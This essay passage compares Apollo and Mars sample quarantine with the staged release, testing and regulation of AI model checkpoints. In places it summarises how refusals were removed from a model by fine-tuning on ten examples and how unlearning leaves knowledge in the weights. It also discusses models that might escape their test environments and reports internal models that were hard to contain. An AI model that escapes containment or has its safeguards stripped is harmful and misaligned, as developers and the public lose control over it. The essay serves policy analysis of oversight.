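Sterilisation also destroys much of the information scientists want from a sample. According to Velbel and colleagues, 86% of the measurements planned for finding living or recently living organisms would fail on a sterilised sample. Of the 160 measurements of geology and the atmosphere, 115 (72%) would still work.

The difference comes from water and organic molecules. Heat drives water out of clays and other minerals that formed in wet conditions. Gamma rays split water into reactive fragments, which change the chemical state of iron and other elements that record what the environment was like. Either treatment breaks up organic molecules, and must do so to kill cells. But heating does not change the isotopes of neodymium and samarium in a lava, for example.

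Sterilisation therefore suits igneous rock, which is unlikely to contain life, but ruins the sediments that Perseverance collected to look for life. Some methods may partly avoid this loss. Chemists could boil powdered rock in water for a day, draw off the liquid and heat it in strong acid for another day, which would break any proteins into single amino acids. The extract should then be safe to study outside containment, though the method would first need testing and approval. Filters could remove particles from gas samples. Ultraviolet light does not penetrate rock, but it might clean the outside of a container, and NASA's *Independent Scientific Review of Biological Assumptions and Planned Ultraviolet Treatment* covers that use.

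### Holding on to a sample

If anyone finds a replicating entity that does not come from Earth in a Mars sample, COSPAR wants the sample to stay in containment unless an effective process sterilises it. The harder case is a sample in which nobody has found life but nobody can rule it out. The European review that Stoll presented recommends high containment until someone can prove the samples harmless, but it also says that nobody can assert that they are entirely free of harmful biological material. Taken literally, those two statements would keep every unsterilised sample in containment permanently, so releasing one will require somebody to accept a probability above zero that it is harmful.

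An alarm is also likely to be false. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of Martian life in the samples, that the tests detect it 90% of the time, and that contamination or odd chemistry triggers them in 5% of lifeless samples. The chance of a true alarm is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%, and the chance of a false one is 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5%, so roughly 85% of alarms would be false.

A false alarm would limit research, because scientists would have to use the receiving laboratory for any measurements that sterilisation would ruin. Velbel and colleagues therefore want plans for extra instruments there. Further tests can correct a false alarm, but only if nobody has sterilised the rock, since that would destroy the evidence that could clear it. Holding the rock is slow, but it lets scientists release or sterilise it later.

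### Releasing a checkpoint in stages

A developer can release a checkpoint by degrees, much as the Apollo committee planned to send doubtful samples to a few approved laboratories.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Small team | A few staff on isolated machines | Delete every copy |
| Wider internal use | Most staff, and the company's own software | Withdraw access, at the cost of disrupting work |
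| Paying users | Anyone with an account | Filter answers, ban users or withdraw the model |
| Public weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing that affects existing copies |

Only the last stage is irreversible by design, though theft could have the same effect at any of the others.

The early stages are safer partly because they involve little use, which also limits what anyone can learn from them. If 50 staff each send 100 requests a day for two weeks, the developer has 70,000 observations. If none of these requests leads to a harmful event, the true rate could still be as high as one in 23,000, by the 3/n rule. At that rate, a public service with 100 million requests a day would have about 4,300 harmful events a day.

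The hazards a developer finds also depend on who is using the model. Staff may notice a model that makes dangerous mistakes on its own, but few of them will try to use it for extortion. Developers mostly see criminal misuse once the model has paying users, and they see what people can do by retraining it only after it is too late to withdraw the weights. They can anticipate some of this by having people attack the model before release, as OpenAI did when it trained dangerous versions of gpt-oss.

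OpenAI tried a different kind of staging in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it initially considered too risky to publish in full. It released the weights of a version with 124 million parameters in February and progressively larger ones in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed in November, when the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI could not have taken back any of these releases. It was relying on people's use of the smaller models to judge how they would use a larger one.

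### Removing a dangerous ability

The closest equivalent to sterilising a model is removing a dangerous ability while leaving its other abilities intact. Developers more often train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the ability in place. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

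"Unlearning" methods go further and try to erase knowledge from a trained model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether these methods succeed. They took models that were supposed to have forgotten a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and asked about others that could not be guessed from the retraining. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the information had remained in the weights.

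Leaving hazardous material out of the training data from the start works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

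*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee and colleagues, describes a method for models that have already learned the material. A developer first suppresses the unwanted ability, then trains a fresh model to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The fresh model learns the behaviour but little of the hidden ability. Because it is a new checkpoint, it needs its own tests.

The Chinese developer Moonshot has tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The failure rate doubled, but the previous model had scored 33%, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the gain between the two models.

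Hacking ability is probably harder to remove from a model than knowledge of pathogens because so much of it is ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a flaw in a program already has most of the abilities needed to exploit one. Velbel and colleagues found a similar difficulty in sterilising rock, because the bonds that keep a microbe alive also carry the scientific information.

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the release (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Anyone with enough computing power can now train the model on the missing material. The 81% describes the model as Moonshot left it, so it is a poor guide to what the model could do after a determined group trained it further.

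AI developers have one advantage over the people planning to sterilise Mars rock. After removing an ability from a model, they can test that same model by trying to bring the ability back, and compare the effort with what it takes to teach a model that never had it. If the treated model relearns much faster, the removal was incomplete.

### Whether a clearance carries over

Three clean missions changed how NASA treated every later load of Moon rock. A clean set of tests on one AI model does much less for the next. The difference comes down to how likely it is that the new object differs from the old ones in a way that matters:

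P = (1 − r) × q + r × q₀

In this simplified formula, P is the chance that the new object is hazardous, r is the chance that it differs from the old objects in some important way, q is the chance that it is hazardous if it doesn't differ, and q₀ is the chance that it is hazardous if it does. Testing the old objects lowers q but does not change q₀.

If people in 1969 gave lunar life a 1% chance, and each mission's tests would have missed it half the time, three clean missions lower q to about 0.13%. If the chance that the next landing site is different in kind, r, is 5% and q₀ is still 1%, P is about 0.17%. For an AI model that is much stronger than its predecessor, r might be 80%. P is then 0.83% if everything else is the same, so the earlier tests have hardly helped. Better tests of the predecessor could not bring P below 0.8%.

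Earlier lunar samples were a good guide to later ones because the Moon had changed little in billions of years and nothing NASA did between missions affected what the next samples would contain. They are a poor precedent for AI models, because developers deliberately make each new model different from the last. A decision to clear Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor for hacking, based on its 33% result, would have been badly out of date one model later.

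Further training changes even a cleared model. Qi and colleagues found that harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals, though less than hostile data did. A customer who adapts a model to answer questions about insurance may loosen its safeguards without meaning to. A clearance should therefore name one exact set of weights, along with the tools and filters the testers assumed.

Many developers would say that this treats each model too much like a new planet. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing a succession of more powerful systems, because people learn how to handle each one from experience with earlier ones. On this view, r is small so long as the steps are small. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo give this view some support in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that many apparently sudden jumps in ability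 came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that finer measures showed steady improvement.

Both impressions can be right. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and the model must get every one right. At 90% reliability per step it succeeds 4% of the time, and at 97% it succeeds 40% of the time. Someone who looked only at completed attacks in two successive models would see a large jump, but could have forecast it by measuring the modest gain in reliability on single steps. A checkpoint saved halfway, at 93.5%, would succeed about 13% of the time, which would serve as a warning.

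Evidence about a model's abilities can help predict those of later models if developers test often and measure finely, but evidence about its behaviour is a less reliable guide. A weak model that never tries to escape from its test environment may have no tendency to do so, or may be unable to see a way out, and its record looks the same in both cases. Developers therefore can't learn much from a model's restraint until they have a model that is able to escape.

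The Space Science Board's 1970 approach allows for both positions. The Board took past results into account, but asked before each mission whether the next site was different enough to need quarantine again. For an AI developer, the equivalent of sampling the lunar highlands or drilling a deep core would be using a new training method, doing a much larger training run or giving the model access to new tools. Any of these changes would put the next model back in quarantine, no matter how well the previous one had behaved.

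## Who sets the rules and who can stop the work

The Space Science Board could advise NASA to quarantine another crew but could not require it. Accounts disagree about whether the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, which oversaw the Apollo quarantine, had more than advisory power.

### The threat behind the committee

On 27 September 1965, before the committee existed, Public Health Service officials met NASA staff in Houston. Elbert King, a NASA geologist, argued that vacuum, ultraviolet light and extreme temperatures had sterilised the lunar surface, so only deeper samples needed strict isolation. James Goddard, who ran the service's Communicable Disease Center (now the CDC), asked whether anyone could be certain that nothing survived in sheltered spots, and nobody could. Goddard wanted a strict quarantine even if it cost $50 million.

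NASA's staff then asked whether the service would let the Apollo crews into the United States if NASA handled them like the Gemini crews, who had only orbited the Earth. The service emphatically said no, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*.

The service could make this threat because it had the legal power to keep communicable diseases out of the country. The Department of Agriculture controlled imports of soil and organisms, and the Department of the Interior protected wildlife. NASA could fly to the Moon without these agencies, but they might object to what it brought back. A month after the meeting, the Houston engineering manager Owen Maynard told staff that they were "morally obligated to prevent any possible contamination of the earth" and should stop assuming that limits on weight, cost and schedule ruled out changes.

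### Six seats out of eleven

NASA began setting up the committee in January 1966, and the agencies signed a formal agreement in August 1967. Michaelsen and Mahoney's 1976 study for NASA, *Organizational Strategies for Protection Against Back Contamination*, found that the agreement gave NASA six of the eleven seats, the Public Health Service two, and Agriculture, Interior and the National Academy of Sciences one each. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) lists nine people under NASA, counting alternates. One of them, Briggs Phillips, was a Public Health Service employee posted to Houston, so some counts give NASA only five of the original eleven members.

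The agreement also weakened the outsiders in other ways. The chairman, David Sencer, came from the Public Health Service, but the executive secretary came from NASA, and the committee could not meet unless someone from NASA attended. It had no voting procedure and no money of its own, so it depended on NASA to pay for any study it wanted. The outside members had full-time jobs elsewhere. The committee's stated functions were to advise, recommend, consider and review, and its aims included avoiding harm to Apollo's operations.

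Michaelsen and Mahoney concluded that NASA created the committee to keep the regulators from acting on their own. In their view, NASA's aim was to get its operations approved rather than to make them safe. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* takes the opposite view of the committee's power, stating that it "had the authority to impose its requirements".

Both descriptions may be partly right. Formally, the committee could only advise, but the agencies behind it could threaten to refuse entry. Lawyers doubted whether the agencies' powers covered an unknown organism or applied in the middle of the Pacific, but NASA never challenged those powers.

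The regulators also gave some of their power back to NASA. In a letter of 2 July 1969, they named Charles Berry, NASA's director of medical research in Houston, as their agent, with authority to impose a quarantine at any point in the Apollo 11 mission. Berry was a reasonable choice, since he had argued for using up to 10% of the lunar samples in safety tests when many scientists wanted a limit of 5%. But he would have had to act against his own employer to stop any of the work.

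### Wolf Vishniac's protest

The National Academy of Sciences gave its seat to Wolf Vishniac, a biologist at the University of Rochester. In February 1967 he argued that if extraterrestrial organisms existed, continued exploration would eventually bring them to Earth whatever precautions anyone took, so he wanted the tests to look only for infectious organisms, not for life in general. Some managers in Houston privately welcomed the idea because it would have made the quarantine much simpler.

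By early 1969 he was worried about the laboratory itself, and complained to Frederick Seitz, the academy's president, that routine equipment did not seem to work. The autoclaves tended to fill with water, and were still doing so on 27 February. He also warned Seitz that nobody on the committee could slow Apollo down, and that NASA was using the program's momentum to ignore the inconvenient parts of the quarantine.

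Vishniac could not force a vote or pay for an inspection. He could appeal to the academy, but it could only advise NASA. Members of the committee then talked to the press, and critical articles followed. NASA agreed to take more care over dust in the spacecraft, but it still planned to open the capsule at sea.

Sencer had more success by threatening NASA. On 7 April he wrote to NASA's administrator that the Public Health Service was preparing to use other facilities in case it could not certify the Houston laboratory. He signed the letter as Assistant Surgeon General and director of the disease centre, not as chairman of the committee. NASA's managers discussed his complaints two days later, and the director of the Apollo programme ordered immediate action.

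### What the deadline did to the committee's demands

In 1965 the Public Health Service wanted no air from inside the capsule to reach the atmosphere after splashdown. By April 1969 the committee asked only for a filter, and on the first mission only if fitting one caused no delay. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* reports that the committee certified the laboratory on 5 June, after Houston had dealt with most of the committee's outstanding questions but before the last rehearsal had started.

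President Kennedy's deadline of a Moon landing by the end of 1969 explains much of this retreat. George Mueller, who ran NASA's manned flights, had admitted to Congress in 1966 that the agency should have recognised the need for the laboratory in 1961, not 1964. By the spring of 1969 it was too late to make up those three years, so insisting on a full repair meant asking for a later landing.

A short delay would probably not have made NASA miss the deadline, though. Its forecast for 1969 allowed two to three months between landing missions. At two-month intervals, NASA could make three attempts before the end of the year if it started in July, or two if it started in September. The committee was therefore weighing a better barrier against the loss of one spare attempt, which mattered, but much less than giving up the goal.

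Michaelsen and Mahoney offer a further explanation. A committee of experts works well when its members want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. Here the members wanted different things, so they needed a way to bargain or a higher authority to appeal to, but the agreement provided neither.

### Who decides about Mars samples

COSPAR's policy is voluntary, though a summary reproduced in *The COSPAR Policy On Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) describes its guidelines as globally supported. In 2017 the United Nations committee on outer space noted the guidelines' role as a reference standard, according to Locke and colleagues, but did not make them compulsory. Following COSPAR's policy is an accepted way for a state to show that it complies with the Outer Space Treaty, but the state may choose another.

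NASA has its own binding requirements for its missions. *NASA's Revised Planetary Protection Policy and Implementation* (Seasly, 2022) describes the version that took effect in September 2021. The head of the NASA directorate responsible for a mission assigns its category. For a restricted return, the agency's chief of safety must agree, on the advice of the planetary protection officer. Before the samples return, the project team must also show that the containment laboratory is ready. This is stricter than the Apollo arrangement, under which the last certificate arrived less than a day before splashdown. But the people who approve a mission still work for the same agency as those who run it.

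The 2021 requirements were due to expire on 24 September 2026. A NASA rule does not always end on its expiry date, since Seasly's slides list a directive as current a month after it expired.

Returning samples from Mars would also need approval from outside NASA. According to slides from the National Academies, the federal policy behind this dates to a 1963 national security memorandum under President Kennedy. A 1977 directive replaced it and requires the president's approval for experiments that might have large-scale or lasting effects on the environment.

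American law separately requires an environmental review. NASA completed one for its Mars plan in 2023, though a new mission design may need another. The agency must study the likely effects, publish them and hear objections, but it does not have to choose the safest option. A court can delay a project if the review was inadequate.

China's promise to follow COSPAR's policy rests on its treaty obligations and its public statements. COSPAR has no inspectors to check whether China keeps the promise, and no penalty to impose if it doesn't.

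### If a state or a company declines

Other governments could do little to stop a state that ignored COSPAR. They could ask for consultations under the Outer Space Treaty, protest, or refuse to cooperate on later missions. A 1972 convention makes a state that launches a space object liable for damage the object causes on Earth, but compensation after a release is a poor substitute for containment. No court or claims commission has decided whether such damage would include an epidemic.

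Whether a company must follow planetary protection rules depends on its government. Locke and colleagues found that NASA has no legal mandate to make American companies follow its planetary protection policy. They also found it unclear whether the Department of Transportation, which licenses launches, could require compliance throughout a mission. Some company representatives told them that NASA's policy does not apply to private missions and should not. In 1969 NASA adopted a regulation that let it quarantine people and objects exposed to extraterrestrial material, but it withdrew the rule in 1991.

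A 2019 case showed how easily a private group can avoid scrutiny. The Arch Mission Foundation put thousands of tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive drying out, aboard an Israeli lander that crashed on the Moon. The foundation's founder later said he had not told the lander's operators. The animals could not have grown on the Moon, so they probably did no harm, but the officials who approved the launch had no chance to consider them.

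### Who can delay a checkpoint inside a company

The developer's own managers are best placed to delay the use of an untested checkpoint. OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee that can hold back a release. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. They share the decision with the company's board and with an independent trust that can elect most of the directors. Safety staff at both companies can recommend a delay, but executives or directors make the final decision.

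A board's formal power may be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days of his dismissal. This suggests that directors may face similar pressure if they try to stop something that employees and investors want, although the dispute was not about stopping a particular model.

### Which laws reach internal use

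California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from that use, and regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state. They must also report serious safety incidents, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let an official order a company to stop using a model.

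New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach. The state legislature passed a version that banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. It is due to take effect in 2027.

It is less clear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that it usually does. The act applies to a system that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, and to one whose output people use there. It exempts testing before a system enters service, and systems built and used solely for scientific research. Apollo Research reads the second exemption narrowly, so a model that helps engineers build the company's next product would not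 qualify.

A company could reply that the rules for general-purpose models refer to placing them "on the market", and that a model used only by staff is not. Apollo Research finds this unpersuasive but calls the question open. Staff normally use a model as part of a larger system, and such integration counts under the act as placing the model on the market. The answer matters because the European Commission's power to make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the market does little if the model was never on the market.

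The EU's code of practice relates to the AI Act much as COSPAR's policy relates to the Outer Space Treaty. Signing the code is an accepted way to show compliance with the act, but not the only one. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and remained bound by the act. A company that departs from the code can still face fines under the act, whereas the treaty has no equivalent penalty.

In the United States, federal testing of AI models depends on agreements with their developers. Carvao (2026) reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements allow government testers to examine models before public release. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its earlier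 work with Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses that the companies then fixed.

| Measure | Does it reach internal use? | Can officials halt a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through risk plans and reports | No, but they can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in a similar way | No, but they can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Yes, if it is on the market |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign | Not through the code itself |
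| US testing agreements | Only by testing unreleased models | No |

None of these measures gives an official clear authority to keep a company's staff from using a checkpoint before anyone has tested it.

### Bills in Congress and doubts among staff

Congress is considering giving the government stronger powers over AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals, none of them law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

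Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but that alone would not cover staff using the model before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

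A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would apply before a checkpoint existed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

The gap around internal use matters more now because companies may keep their strongest models to themselves. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their best internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

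Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. A law that required approval only before release would not apply to models that companies kept internal.

### The same organisation on both sides

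NASA designed the Apollo missions, paid for the quarantine laboratory and ran most of the quarantine. It would have lost money and prestige from a delay, while a lunar disease would have harmed everyone. AI developers are in a similar position. They train the models, run most of the tests and set most of the thresholds, and they lose out if they wait. They also gain from using a model internally early, because a better model can help their staff build the next one.

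Michaelsen and Mahoney argued that a containment programme needs people who take the danger seriously, knowledge of how to reduce it, and the money and legal power to act. For Apollo, these were spread across different groups. NASA had the money, the regulators had whatever legal power existed, and scientists across the country had the knowledge.

AI companies have both the money and much of the knowledge, and the employee fears that Axios reported suggest that some people there are also concerned. That is an improvement on Houston, where many staff thought the danger was absurd. But unless worried employees have a way to influence release dates, their position is much like Vishniac's.

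### The case for an outside body with power to halt

Apollo offers fairly good evidence that NASA responded more readily to threats than to advice. Houston had resisted the committee's requests for a filter since about 1966, but the refusal to admit unquarantined astronauts led to changes in the plans for the laboratory, the capsule and the recovery ships. Sencer's April letter got a response in two days.

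Apollo also shows the danger of relying on an internal office. NASA created an Office of Life Sciences in March 1960, partly because of concern about extraterrestrial organisms, and abolished it in a reorganisation in November 1961. OpenAI announced a team for controlling future superintelligent systems in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later. A company cannot abolish an outside regulator this way, although the regulator can still lose its funding.

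A regulator with the power to stop work may still not use it. In July 1969, everyone involved knew that refusing entry to three astronauts returning as heroes was almost unthinkable. A regulator whose only power is that drastic will be tempted to accept half measures, as Sencer's committee did. Smaller powers, such as withholding a certificate for one laboratory or one use of a model, would be easier to apply early.

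### Delay, expertise and rivals abroad

Michaelsen and Mahoney listed the committee's weaknesses but still preferred to give NASA sole responsibility for preventing contamination. They thought one agency could coordinate the work more easily, and they trusted NASA's management record. They also worried that regulators, who did not share NASA's schedule, might keep extending deadlines in search of certainty. Their plan depended on Congress making containment one of NASA's legal duties and on NASA creating a strong life sciences office. The earlier office was short-lived, which is a reason to doubt that the new one would have lasted.

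Critics of government testing for AI make the same point about delay. Carvao quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who warned that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepted reviews if they took "a few days or a few weeks". Even a review of a few weeks would matter to a company that releases two models 29 days apart. Sencer's committee had to decide before anyone knew that the Moon was lifeless and that a delay to Apollo 11 would have protected nobody.

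Outsiders' lack of expertise is a stronger objection to giving them control of the details. In 1966 a congressman complained that NASA employees held seven of the nine places on the board that chose the laboratory's site. Mueller replied that they were the people who knew what the laboratory needed. Later the Apollo 10 crew, rather than the committee, saw the danger of undressing in the lunar module.

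Outsiders were better at finding faults. Goddard asked the question that NASA's experts could not answer, and in February 1969 visiting advisers from the regulatory agencies found broken equipment, too few technicians and poor test plans. The US government's AI testers seem useful in a similar way, since they have found weaknesses that the companies then fixed themselves. That supports letting an outside body decide whether a barrier is good enough while leaving its design to the developer.

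The last objection is that a halt at home would help rivals abroad. Kennedy set his deadline during a race with the Soviet Union. NASA recounts that by the mid-1960s President Johnson no longer worried that the Soviets would reach the Moon first and control it, but the deadline continued to shape the quarantine. American leaders had also underestimated the Soviets, who were still building a Moon rocket. One of these rockets exploded at its launch site on 3 July 1969, less than two weeks before Apollo 11 took off.

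The competition in AI is easier to see, and an American regulator could not halt a Chinese developer. But China already requires security assessments for many generative AI services offered to the public, so American companies would not be the only ones facing such a requirement if the United States mandated a review before release. The Chinese rules apply to public services and do not cover what a developer's own staff may do with an untested model.
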